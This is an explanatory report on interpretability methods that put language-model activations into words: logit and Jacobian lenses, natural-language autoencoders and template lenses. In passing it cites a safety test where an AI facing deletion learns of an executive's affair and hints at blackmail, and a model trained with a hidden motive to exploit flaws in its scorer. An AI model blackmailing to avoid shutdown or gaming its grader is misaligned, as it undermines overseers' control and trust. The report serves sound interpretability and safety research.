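# Reading language-model activations in words with natural-language autoencoders, template lenses and oracle lenses

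## Activations and what it takes to put one into words

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. It holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. An activation can carry information that never reaches the model's output, but nobody can read that information directly from several thousand raw numbers. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have published three methods for turning an activation into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models in which one writes a paragraph about an activation and the other rebuilds the activation from that paragraph alone. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee,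 Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the template lens, which scores an activation against a fixed list of words, and the oracle lens, which proposes short phrases whose directions add up to part of the activation.

Earlier, simpler methods translate an activation into the model's own output vocabulary. Their shortcomings explain much of the newer methods' design.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

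A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each input token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers.

A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds the update on top. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write it as a plain sum, which in slightly shortened notation is:

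$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the input token. $\text{Attn}_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$'s attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the contribution of the rest of the layer, which works on one position at a time. From here on, "activation" means the vector $h_\ell$ at one layer $\ell$ and one token position.

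At the bottom of the stack, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the top, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, a fixed table of numbers with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This scores each token by the dot product of its row with the vector, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. The score is large when the row and the vector point the same way. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

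### An activation as a sum of directions

The obvious way to read an activation would be to find out what each of its numbers stands for. This mostly fails. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated concepts, and in the residual stream, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out the individual coordinates in the first place. Directions work better. On the usual working assumption, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

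$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. To invent an example, the activation at the end of a sentence about Paris might be three parts "France", two parts "past tense", and small amounts of a few other things.

A model seems to represent many more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts are present at any moment, the small overlaps between their directions cause little interference. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Describing an activation therefore requires picking a few directions out of an enormous set, when every direction has some faint, meaningless overlap with the activation.

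Researchers dispute how far the assumption holds. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, that some concepts have their own direction, but list several counterexamples to the strong version, that all concepts do. Some features spread over several dimensions or interact in ways that addition cannot express. An instrument that rebuilds activations by adding up directions will presumably miss this content.

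Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the standard tool for finding the directions. An SAE learns a large dictionary of them by reconstructing many activations, each from only a few entries. The training doesn't label the entries, so a person or another model has to read the texts where an entry is most active and guess what they have in common. Some entries respond to a concept with a name, such as numerical limits in one example from Gurnee and colleagues. But much of the dictionary tracks narrow details of the text. Another entry they examined responds to the loop variable in code that counts down, and another to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an SAE can have unpredictable gaps in coverage, and that its output is still a weighted sum of items from a fixed list.

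### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens turns activations into tokens using the model's existing unembedding matrix, $W_U$. In 2020 a researcher writing under the name nostalgebraist applied the unembedding directly to activations from the middle layers of GPT-2. Many of the resulting tokens made sense as early guesses at the next word. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this method as setting all later updates to zero. It works to the extent that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is a fair approximation for later layers and a poor one for earlier layers. On some models the method fails almost entirely. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two openly available models, Belrose and colleagues found that the top token was often the input token for more than half the layers.

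The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, corrects for what the remaining layers do. Suppose someone nudges the activation $h_\ell$ at position $t$ by a tiny amount. The nudge travels up through the later layers and shifts the final vector at that position and at every later position $t'$. For a small enough nudge the relation is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it completely: each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of $h_\ell$. The J-lens takes the average of these matrices:

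$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right]$$

Here $h_L(t')$ is the final vector at position $t'$, $h_\ell(t)$ is the activation at position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, which runs over starting positions, over the current and all later target positions, and over a thousand text samples of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above. To read an activation, one multiplies it by this matrix and then carries on as the model does at its top layer:

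$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Every token in the vocabulary receives a score, and the top few tokens serve as the description. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the logit lens.

The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors, one per token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) interprets each vector as the direction in which a small step of a given length raises its token's score the most, on average over contexts.

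The Jacobian is averaged over prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to bring up a concept with how that prompt happens to use it. In a made-up example with four prompts, a small push along one direction raises the score of "seven" by 0.2 in every prompt. It raises the score of "Tuesday" by 0.9 in one prompt, which contains a calendar, and lowers it by 0.3 in each of the other three. The averages are 0.2 for "seven" and zero for "Tuesday". Averaging keeps the links that hold across contexts, so the lens picks out words that the activation would make the model more likely to say if the occasion arose, whether or not the present text calls for them. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes this as information that the model does not output but could output if asked.

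Two experiments by Gurnee and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5 show the difference. In one, the researchers told the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top J-lens token was "orange" over a range of middle layers. It switched to "edly", the fragment the model was about to write, only in the last few layers. In the other experiment, the researchers told the model that a thought might have been planted in its activations, then added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the activations on the user's message. The model mentioned lightning only at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. When the researchers planted other concepts, the model named them in most trials.

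The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues also uses one matrix per layer, but learns it, together with an offset, by training the readout to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on an unstated step, "Mars". The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers and fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onward. Over six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the J-lens recovered more of the steps than either of the other lenses, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which its developers consider an advantage. The developers also assembled the test prompts, and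 they say that the logit lens captures much of the same content in practice.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives coherent words from about 38% to 92% of the way up through the layers. Below that range its readouts are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason to suspect the lens. They show that if activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the averaged Jacobian would be exactly the best linear predictor of the model's average current and future final-layer vector. Real activations are not Gaussian and real layers are not linear, and in the open model Qwen3-8B the error from both causes grew with the layer's distance from the top. This doesn't prove that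 the early layers hold anything the model could put into words, but it makes noisy readouts weak evidence that they don't.

In the same paper, a small minority of position pairs contributes most of the lens's average, which limits how fully the lens covers what the model might say later. These pairs mainly link a position to itself and its near neighbors, or involve a few unusually influential positions in the text. When Yan and colleagues kept only the top 10% to 20% of positions by influence, the lens got better at recovering intermediate concepts.

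### The J-space

A ranked list of tokens tends to be repetitive, because near-synonyms have similar vectors and score well together. To get an inventory instead of a ranking, Gurnee and colleagues look for a small set of J-lens vectors that add up to something close to the activation:

$$h \approx a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_k v_k, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

If "sea" already accounts for part of the activation, the weight on "ocean" reflects only what it adds. The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can express exactly. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so without a limit on $k$, the number of J-lens vectors in the sum, they could typically add up to any activation, and in many different ways. The weights can't be negative, so a description lists what is present and never subtracts a concept.

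The usual limit is $k = 25$. It comes from adding J-lens vectors one at a time until the next one improves the approximation no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this happens at a median of about 25 vectors. Barez and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the range of layers where the lens works best. This report follows Gurnee and colleagues in using it to mean a set of vectors that exists at every layer.

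The J-space part of an activation is small, never more than a tenth by its discoverers' measure, but it strongly affects what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They then swapped the chosen item for another in the activations at every token position. When they swapped only the J-space part of each concept's vector, the substitute reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest of the vector, scaled to the same size.

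### What single tokens leave out

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts that a single token expresses. In one safety test, an AI system learns that it faces deletion and finds out about an executive's affair. The J-lens readout on this transcript contains "black" and "ext", and a reader has to guess that these are the starts of "blackmail" and "extortion". Similarly, "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues report that averaging the scores of a word's fragments does not help. The method is also hard to extend to words of several tokens, because the gradient for such a word depends on the model having already produced its first tokens.

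A second limit, which would remain even with a perfect vocabulary, is that the readout is unordered. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean that the model has worked out how many legs a spider has, or that eight spiders have come up along with something about legs. Expressing who did what to whom, or whether something is true or only being considered, takes at least a phrase and often a sentence. The template lens is meant to address the first limit by giving whole words a direction, while the oracle lens and the NLA are meant to address both.

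### Scoring a reconstruction

Longer descriptions are easier to read and also easier to make up. One check is to hide the activation, try to rebuild it from the description alone, and measure how close the result comes. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the mean of all activations. The numerator is the squared error of the reconstruction. The denominator is the squared error of a lazy strategy that ignores the description and guesses the mean every time. Suppose there are just two activations, (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their mean is (2, 2), and guessing it gives a squared error of 2 for each. Reconstructions of (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) have a squared error of 0.5 each, so the FVE is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A perfect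 reconstruction scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse than the mean scores below 0. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale all activations to length one before they do this, so their score concerns only the direction of an activation and not its size.

An FVE depends on what counts as variation, and three operations bear on that.

**Mean-centering** subtracts the average activation from each activation. Activations usually share a large component that is unrelated to the particular text, and centering removes it. For example, the activations (101, 2) and (99, −2) point in almost the same direction. Subtracting their mean, (100, 0), leaves (1, 2) and (−1, −2), which point in opposite directions.

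**Covariance** is a table of how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. For the two centered vectors above, the first coordinate has a variance of 1 (the average of its squared values) and the second has a variance of 4. Their covariance is 2, the average of the products 1 × 2 and −1 × −2. It is positive because the two coordinates rise and fall together.

**Whitening** uses the covariance to rescale the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, whitening divides the first by 10, its standard deviation, and leaves the second unchanged. A description that allows perfect recovery of the first coordinate but gives no information about the second has an ordinary FVE of 100/101, or about 0.99. After whitening, the same description scores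 0.5 because the two coordinates count equally.

Real activations can be this lopsided. Belrose and colleagues found that in Pythia 12B, another open model, two outlier dimensions dominate the covariance from layer 4 onward. An ordinary FVE for such a model could depend more on those two dimensions than on all the others. Whitening removes this distortion but introduces another, because it gives full weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary and which may be mostly noise.

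Three questions therefore apply to any instrument that puts activations into words: what the description is allowed to contain, how it is turned back into a vector, and what the instrument was trained to get right. In the J-space decomposition, the description is a weighted list of at most 25 tokens. Adding up the J-lens vectors of those tokens, scaled by their weights, turns the description back into a vector. The method involves no training, only an average of derivatives taken from the model itself.

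## How a natural-language autoencoder is built and trained

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after converting it into an internal code (Šekrst and Geld, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The code is usually a short list of numbers, but in a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) it is a few paragraphs of English that describe an activation. The description can contain any text, and training rewards only accurate reconstruction of the activation.

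Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes building an NLA from three copies of one language model. The first, the target model, stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second, the activation verbalizer (AV), learns to write text about an activation. The third, the activation reconstructor (AR), learns to rebuild the activation from that text.

### The verbalizer

A language model converts each input token into a vector called an embedding. Embeddings have the same length as activations, so the verbalizer can take in an activation in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector should go. They replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, and the verbalizer generates a description one token at a time. It receives neither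 the text that the target model was processing nor the activations at neighboring positions. It samples each token at random according to its probabilities, so two descriptions of the same activation can differ.

The length of the inserted vector matters. The researchers rescale each activation to a constant length, $\alpha$, which in the open models is much larger than the length of a typical token embedding. They suspect that a large $\alpha$ lets the vector pass through the early layers almost unchanged and reach layers whose weights can already use such an activation. This is plausible because each layer adds an update to the vector in the residual stream, and the same update turns a longer vector less. A perpendicular update of length 5 turns a vector of length 100 by about 3 degrees, but it turns a vector of length 5 by 45 degrees.

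To choose $\alpha$, the researchers trained trial verbalizers at several scales, once with the correct description for each activation and once with the descriptions shuffled. A verbalizer that can read the activation should do better on the correct pairs, so they picked the scale with the largest gap between the two. Setting $\alpha$ to the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer came close to the results of this search across several open models. They kept $\alpha$ fixed during the later stages of training. In informal tests, a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by adding a fixed vector) worked slightly better than a constant, and they weakly recommend it for future versions. In *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA*, the outside developer ceselder instead adds the activation to the residual stream at layer 1 and leaves the embedding alone.

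### The reconstructor

The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that ends at layer $\ell$, the layer the activations come from. Its input is a second fixed prompt, which introduces the description as a summary of some text. The reconstruction comes from the vector $a$ that has built up at the last token of this prompt by layer $\ell$:

$$\hat h = W a + b$$

Training sets the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ along with the rest of the reconstructor. The map is useful because $a$ is the model's state after processing a prompt that contains a description, whereas the target activation is its state partway through the original text. Šekrst and Geld describe these as two regions of the same space, with the map carrying one into the other. A small outside reproduction based on the released code, which AlexWortega documents in *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, starts training with $W$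 as the identity matrix and omits $b$, so the reconstruction is initially just $a$.

Leaving out the upper layers makes the reconstructor smaller. For the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the released verbalizer has 71 billion parameters and the reconstructor 47 billion, according to kitft's *NLA Models*, the page that hosts the trained pairs. Because the reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's lower layers, when it processes a description of a train delay it probably forms some of the same representations that the target formed while processing a news item about one, which helps it reconstruct the activation. For the same reason, a description that repeated the news item would score very well.

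### One error, two kinds of training

Both halves of the NLA minimize the same quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{AV}_\phi(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h-\text{AR}_\theta(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $z$ is a description that the verbalizer samples for it, and $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the parameters of the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The formula averages the squared reconstruction error over activations and descriptions. It has no term that measures whether $z$ is true or written in English.

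Because the vectors have length one, the squared error equals $2(1-\cos)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, 2 for a perpendicular vector and 4 for one pointing the opposite way (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*).

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, with a description as input and the activation as target. Because a small change in the reconstructor's parameters $\theta$ makes a small change in its output, the training program can compute the gradient of the error directly and adjust $\theta$ to reduce it.

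The verbalizer's side is harder. Its parameters affect the error only by changing which descriptions come up, and a description consists of whole tokens. A token can't change by a small amount, so there is no gradient to follow from the error back through the text. The probability of each description does change smoothly, however. If $e(z)$ is the error that description $z$ leads to and $p_\phi(z\mid h)$ is its probability, a standard identity gives the gradient of the average error for one activation:

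$$\nabla_\phi \sum_z p_\phi(z\mid h)\,e(z)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[e(z)\,\nabla_\phi\log p_\phi(z\mid h)\right]$$

The right-hand side can be estimated from just a sample of descriptions and their errors, which makes the task a reinforcement learning problem. The verbalizer produces several descriptions, each is scored by the reconstructor's error, and training makes those with lower error more probable.

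For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares several outputs for the same input with one another. Some older algorithms train an additional model to estimate how good an output should be, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the removal of that model as GRPO's advantage. In the usual version, each output's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage:

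$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Some activations are harder to reconstruct than others, so a mediocre description of an easy activation may have a smaller error than an excellent description of a hard one. Comparing within the group avoids this problem because each description is compared only with other descriptions of the same activation.

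### The warm start

Starting this process from two plain copies of the target model works badly. The verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding, so it produces nonsense. In some early runs that started this way, the text became garbled. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) still rose, because the reconstructor had learned to decode strings that meant nothing to a human reader.

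The researchers therefore begin with supervised training on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They cut snippets of text off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each snippet and writes a description of it, called a summary. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

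The "summary" requested from Claude is a list of the four or five most important features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The prompt tells Claude to concentrate on what such a model must be "thinking about" where the text stops. The features may include syntax, genre, the direction of an argument or likely next words, but the last one has to describe the very end of the snippet. In the paper's example, a history of the Korean Joseon dynasty breaks off in the middle of the word "Joseon". Claude's features include the chronicle's formal style and the cabinet meeting the text has just announced. The last feature is that the unfinished name has to be completed first.

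Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". They wanted the verbalizer to start close to its eventual task of describing what a model is processing. But Claude never receives the activation. It reads the text and guesses what a model would make of it, so the verbalizer is first trained to produce, from an activation, the guesses that a well-informed reader would make from the text. The researchers expect this to introduce biases, but they don't know what kind. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary documents, where Claude has no assistant character to speculate about, and they say they did not study this carefully.

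The finished NLAs still write in the format of Claude's summaries, which are short paragraphs with bold headings. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post from the interpretability site Neuronpedia, noticed that the released open models write three paragraphs, the first two about the wider context and the last about the token itself. The warm start probably explains this too. According to AlexWortega, the prompt in the released code specifies two or three features, and the prompt in the paper reserves the last feature for the end of the text.

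A more serious concern is that the NLA may keep the content of the guesses as well as their form. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by changing the guesses, for example by asking Claude to express a love of Carthage in every response. It also tried completely implausible guesses. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as one that had started from plausible guesses, and nearly all its descriptions remained implausible. Reinforcement learning can correct the warm start only to the extent that better descriptions appear among the samples and lead to smaller errors, which rarely happened in that experiment.

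### The KL penalty and the logarithm

One of two additions to the verbalizer's training is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Šekrst and Geld explain that it compares the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities with those it had right after the warm start. The penalty is largest for big shifts toward previously unlikely tokens. For example, if a nonsense token's probability rises from one in a million to 0.5, that token contributes about 6.6 to the divergence. A sensible word whose probability doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 contributes about 0.28. The penalty therefore discourages private codes but still allows new content in familiar language.

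The divergence term has a small weight. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) multiplied it by 0.01 when they retrained an NLA on Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, and AlexWortega used 0.05.

The second addition is to make the reward the negative logarithm of the error, so halving the error raises the reward by the same amount whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.08 to 0.04. The researchers introduced the logarithm because Gemma-3-27B, another open model, occasionally produces activations far longer than the rest, which led to enormous squared errors. They now rescale every vector before computing errors, so that reason no longer applies. Informal tests suggest that the logarithm may do harm. Without it, training converged more slowly and results were slightly worse on one kind of test, but the text was considerably better written and more coherent at the same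 FVE. Bazzani and Mossing use the plain negative error.

Neither the warm start nor the penalty guarantees informative text. In AlexWortega's reproduction, every run that used only the logarithmic reward collapsed into stock phrases such as "Immediate semantic expectations", while FVE rose from 0.353 after the warm start to 0.40. AlexWortega attributes this to the reconstructor memorizing the template, but that can only be part of the explanation. Identical text for every activation would always produce the same reconstruction, so FVE could not exceed zero. The words that filled the template must still have differed between activations.

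Adding a second reward, for descriptions that fit their own activation better than the others in the batch, prevented the collapse and gave an FVE of 0.382. The experiment was small, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, about 22,000 warm-start examples for each half, and 200 evaluation activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a gradual decline in writing quality on much larger models, but no collapse of this sort.

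### One training step in numbers

This example uses invented numbers and activations with two coordinates. Suppose the target model has processed "The last train to Oslo was cancelled because of", and its activation at the final token, rescaled to length one, is $h = (0.6, 0.8)$.

The verbalizer samples three descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each into a vector. The error is the squared distance between that vector and $h$. For description A, the error is $(0.6-0.8)^2+(0.8-0.6)^2=0.08$. The reward is the negative natural logarithm of the error, and each description's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the other two.

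| Description | Reconstruction | Error | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: news of a cancelled train, cause about to follow | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | 2.53 | +1.35 |
| B: restaurant review, name of a dish about to follow | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.22 | −1.04 |
| C: travel article about a northern city | (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.92 | −0.32 |

Training raises the probability that the verbalizer assigns to A's tokens given this activation, lowers that of B's by a somewhat smaller amount and lowers that of C's a little. The KL penalty discourages changes that move the verbalizer far from its warm-started state. The logarithm in the reward stretches the differences between good reconstructions and compresses those between bad ones, so C scores worse relative to A. With the plain negative error as the reward, the advantages of A, B and C would be +1.18, −1.27 and +0.09, and training would make C very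 slightly more probable.

The reconstructor now trains on the same three descriptions as regression examples, all with the target $(0.6, 0.8)$. The loss is the average reconstruction error, about 0.43, and one gradient step moves all three reconstructions toward the target. A step much larger than a real one might move the output for B from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.96, 0.28)$, halving its error from 0.80 to 0.40.

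Each training step updates the verbalizer and the reconstructor in parallel on the same batch. The verbalizer's rewards are calculated as if the reconstructor were fixed during the step, and the reconstructor's gradient doesn't reach the verbalizer.

B is false, but the reconstructor still learns to map it to the right activation. The rest of the training data limits this. If the verbalizer also writes "restaurant review" for activations from real restaurant reviews, those examples pull the reconstruction for B back toward restaurants. B then reconstructs the Oslo activation poorly, and the verbalizer learns not to use it for that sentence. If the verbalizer wrote B mainly for cancelled trains, there would be no such pull, and the two models could keep using B to mean cancelled trains. Training favors descriptions that the two models use consistently. True descriptions have an advantage because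 both models already know English when training begins, but the reconstruction error alone doesn't penalize a false description that is used consistently.

In a real training run, Bazzani and Mossing sample eight descriptions for each of 256 activations per step. Over 500 steps, that comes to about a million descriptions of 128,000 activations. Before this, their warm start used five positions from each of 100,000 web documents, with descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

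### Progress and cost

The warm start typically brings FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished NLAs in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reach 0.6 to 0.8. After the warm start, FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the total number of steps by the same factor. If going from 100 to 1,000 steps added 0.1, the next 0.1 would take another 9,000 steps.

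The researchers trained NLAs for three Claude models: Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The NLA for Opus, the largest of the three, had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of five tests of what the descriptions reveal. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size because the researchers chose a different training budget for each model. It does suggest that FVE is a poor guide to which of two NLAs is more useful when their target models differ. For the released NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, kitft reports an FVE of 0.752 in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, measured on text drawn from the same mix of chat transcripts and web text as the training data.

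Reinforcement learning on two language models at once takes the most compute in training. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours. A well-funded laboratory can afford this, but the compute needed grows with the size of the target model, and the researchers warn that it may become prohibitive for the largest ones.

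AlexWortega and ceselder cut costs by training only small sets of added weights, called adapters, and leaving the copied models unchanged. AlexWortega paid about $22 for the warm-start descriptions. An NLA can also work with more than one model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues reused the released NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of their target models, and reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model.

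Reading activations also takes a lot of computation, although it requires only the verbalizer. Each description from the Claude NLAs is about 500 tokens long. Since the verbalizer is as large as the target model, describing the activation at a single token takes on the order of 500 times as much computation as processing that token. Reading every position in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider transcripts of about that length the practical limit for doing so. They therefore apply NLAs to selected parts of longer transcripts.

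The open models produce shorter descriptions. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions averaged 130 tokens, with a maximum of 150. They generated 4.7 million descriptions, which at that average is about 600 million tokens. In *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming*, a small length penalty during reinforcement learning made descriptions about 40% shorter and lowered FVE by only 0.015.

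### Earlier and parallel versions

Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method while a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had already independently proposed a similar architecture in 2023, which they called a Consistency Lens. Roger later advised the NLA project in its early stages.

Slava Chalnev developed nearly the same design at about the same time as the Anthropic team and published it as an interim report, *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. The name comes from translation, where a sentence translated into another language and back should come back roughly unchanged. Chalnev's version reads the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. One adapted copy of the model writes up to 128 tokens about an activation, and another turns the text back into a vector. After a supervised warm-up on about 50,000 examples, Chalnev ran 4,000 steps of GRPO with four descriptions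 per activation. The reward was the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed vectors, which ranks descriptions in the same order as squared error when the vectors have length one. A KL penalty kept the text close to what the unmodified model would write.

The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original activations. The descriptions were also specific enough to tell most activations apart. When Chalnev generated one for each of 1,000 activations and looked for the activation closest to each reconstruction, it was the original 95.7% of the time. But many descriptions got details wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the description at one token was about Sarah giving away marbles.

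The most informative difference from Anthropic's version is the warm-up. Chalnev took the warm-up examples from two tasks, answering questions about a model's behavior and predicting the tokens around an activation, rather than from a stronger model's summaries. The finished descriptions were mostly guesses at the surrounding text, and Chalnev doubts that they describe the activation well. Chalnev expects reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever the warm-up teaches, whether that is describing the activation or guessing the text. The comparison is loose because the two projects also differ in model, layer and scale, but it fits the other evidence that an NLA's style of description comes largely from its warm-up and much less from the reconstruction objective.

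### What kind of description results

An example from Bazzani and Mossing shows the typical format. The source text is an announcement that mentions Cornell gift cards and ends with "the Korean Language Program would like to raise awareness of". Their baseline NLA wrote three paragraphs. The first gets the topic right, describing a student organization that promotes Korean language and culture, but wrongly places it at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The second describes the promotional tone. The third quotes the closing words as "the awareness of" and gets the direction of the sentence right, listing possible continuations such as Korean culture and Korean language learning.

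Free prose avoids the limits of an unordered list of tokens, but it mixes several kinds of statement without labeling them. In the Korean example, some phrases are about the text so far, some are about what comes next, and some appear in quotation marks although the source doesn't contain them.

Each NLA reads a single layer. In the main comparison's three Claude NLAs, this layer is two-thirds of the way up the model. The depth is similar in the four released open models: layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, 32 and 41 in the two Gemma-3 models, and 53 in Llama-3.3-70B. The choice of layer can determine what the descriptions mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from an NLA just below the middle of the model mentioned the scoring system, while those from NLAs at two-thirds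 depth often named particular flaws but didn't mention the system. Reading another layer properly requires training another NLA or changing the design so that the verbalizer receives several layers at once, as Bazzani and Mossing have since done.

An NLA of the original design also reads one token position at a time. A model can spread information over many tokens, but each description covers only what has reached its position by the layer being read. Following a train of thought therefore requires reading many descriptions side by side, with the resources given above needed to produce them.

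Finally, the claims in a description have no weights, unlike the tokens in a J-space decomposition. If an NLA writes "formal tone" and "Korean culture" in the same paragraph, the text doesn't show which accounts for more of the activation, or whether either accounts for any of it. The reconstructor turns the whole description into a single vector, so the error is also measured for the whole description. The only way to measure one claim's contribution is to delete it, run the reconstructor again and see how much the error changes.

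## The template lens and its fixed list of words

The template lens scores and ranks the words on a list chosen in advance. Each word on the list has its own direction, even one like "photosynthesis", which the Jacobian lens (J-lens) can show only as a fragment. A natural-language autoencoder can write anything about an activation, but the claims in its description don't have individual scores.

### Building a template

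The template lens relies on what activations have in common when the model is about to output a given word. It avoids the gradients that make the J-lens hard to extend to words of several tokens.

In an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues start from a list of roughly 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, they ask Claude to write short passages that lead up to $w$ and stop just before it. The topic, framing and register vary from passage to passage, and $w$ itself never appears. An invented passage for "photosynthesis" might read "Leaves turn sunlight into sugar by a process called". The researchers run the target model over the passages, record the activation at the last token of each, and average these activations to get $\mu_w$. Since the passages differ in most other respects, the average should mainly keep what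 goes with $w$ coming next. The template is then

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over the passages for all words, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small number. Each layer has its own set of templates.

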